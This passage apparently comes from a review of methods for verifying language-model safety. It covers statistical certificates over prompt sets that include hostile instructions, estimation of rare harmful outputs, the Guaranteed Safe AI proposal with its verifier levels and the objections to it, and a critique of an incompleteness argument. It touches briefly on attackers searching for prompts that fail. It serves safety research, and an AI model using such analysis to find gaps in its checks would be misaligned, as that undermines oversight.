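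This larger set combines each of 50 requests with 100 to 200 hostile instructions, so it contains at most 10,000 prompts. BEAVER needed less than 25 minutes for 300 prompts, so it could check all 10,000 in about 14 hours, which would remove the sampling error. The certificate would still not apply to a prompt outside the set, such as a new type of attack.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to describe larger sets of inputs. It presents a programming language in which a user defines a graph of related facts or questions and a rule for turning random parts of it into prompts. In one test, Qwen-VL had to advise a self-driving car, and the certificate shows with high confidence that at most 10% of its answers are safe when the car has to turn right in the rain. Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantee that deployed systems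 can get, because such large input spaces inevitably contain some failures. As with seeds, an attacker can still look for the prompts that fail.

Testing each prompt once can also be misleading. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 10,000 responses to each harmful request. With few responses per request, one Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than a Qwen model, but after 1,000 responses per request, the order had reversed.

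Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look for such rare responses by steering the search towards harmful text. They add up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses they find, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm, however unreliable the steering is. But as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, a lower bound can show that a prompt is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

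### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Some failures are so rare that random prompts almost never trigger them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often small transformers would choose a particular next token on random prompts from a precisely defined distribution. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

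One method, importance sampling, draws prompts that are more likely to trigger the token and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution produces a prompt 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts for one thousandth as much. The estimates are correct on average, but if the search finds no prompt that triggers the token, the estimate is zero.

The alternative works with the network's internal values, so it doesn't have to find such a prompt. It splits the values from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial cases this way. The estimate is the share of these cases that would produce the token. It's accurate only if the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

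Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the better of the two. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach because it might lead to training methods that reduce rare failures nobody has found.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events. The paper's new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, ten steps with a probability of one in eight each give about one in a billion. If overestimates and underestimates count the same, the new method was more accurate than recombination on models with one and four layers and about equal on a model with two. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, recombination's overestimates can be an advantage.

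All these results are estimates with no guaranteed bound on their error, for models with at most four layers. The prompts in Wu and Hilton's study are made of tokens drawn independently at random, so they don't resemble real conversations. A tiny probability can still leave many dangerous prompts, and an attacker needs only one. If one in a billion of all 1,000-token prompts triggers an output, about 10^4690 prompts trigger it.

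### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in AI systems that could cause great harm. They propose that such systems should come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. The proposal ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantees:

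| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | informal tests, or a standard set of tests |
| 3 | tests generated at random from templates |
| 4–5 | an automated search for failures, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever, which at level 7 starts where failures seem likely |
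| 8 | the same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | a proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. The level a method reaches depends on which inputs the claim covers. BEAVER proves a bound for a single prompt, which would be level 9, but its results cover only a sample of all possible prompts.

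The world model is necessary because harm depends on what happens after the system answers. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the user and the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would avoid this problem, but then somebody has to find out what it believes. A simpler measure of harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

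The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, much like certifying an image when it arrives, so the guarantee doesn't have to cover every prompt in advance. The AI can then remain a black box, but the check still needs a specification and a world model.

Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the proposal's co-authors, describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into a Python program, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. The proof applies only to the program, so users benefit only if they run the program instead of the network. The proof was also possible because addition has an exact definition, which harmless advice lacks.

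### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that nobody can build a sufficiently accurate world model. One of the proposal's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects any sequence that could help make a pathogen. This requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that such plans require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues' near-term goals include a machine that provably refuses a fixed list of known pathogens. This is much more realistic, but the machine wouldn't recognise a new pathogen.

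Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This guarantee accounts for errors in the model, but it can be weak. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Reaching 99% would require a chance of error of about 0.001% per step.

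They also argue that an AI can't carry out complicated dangerous plans unless the world is predictable enough to model. But the AI needs to predict only the results of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is worthwhile, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

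Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified systems can compete with general-purpose AI. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for making AI itself safe. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the costs to fall once good specifications and tools exist, because developers can reuse them for new systems. They also expect AI to do much of the proof writing. This would help with the verifier, but people would still have to agree on what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verification as one of several approaches to develop alongside testing, and think narrow successes, such as secure login systems, would be useful even if the larger plan fails.

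### Does incompleteness rule out verification?

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no much shorter program can print them.

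Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. By the theorem, if a fixed formal system proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs, then for every sufficiently large n it can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

To see why, suppose it could. A program could then go through all proofs until it found one of these statements, and print the x in it. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits if n is a million. So x would have a short description, which contradicts K(x) > n.

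The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The contradiction comes entirely from the claim that K(x) > n, but a safety verifier only has to prove P(x). For example, if the policy requires every output to begin with a 0, about half of all outputs comply. Most of these are highly complex, but a verifier can certify each one by reading its first digit.

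The argument sets no limit on verifying a single model. If the lengths of prompts and responses are limited, there are only finitely many cases, and none has a complexity above some fixed number. If a program can also decide whether each case complies, running it on all of them is a complete proof. This is possible in principle, but the proof would be far too long to carry out, and the hardness results for neural networks suggest that a shorter one won't always exist.

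Verification over unbounded families of cases does have limits in principle, though for a different reason. Wadhwa and colleagues note that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a property such as security. This matters for a model that writes software, but a verifier can still prove many programs secure and reject the rest, including some that are secure.

Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the paper's conclusion that complex outputs can't be verified. The paper defines verification as the existence of such a proof, so outputs that can't be verified wouldn't have one.
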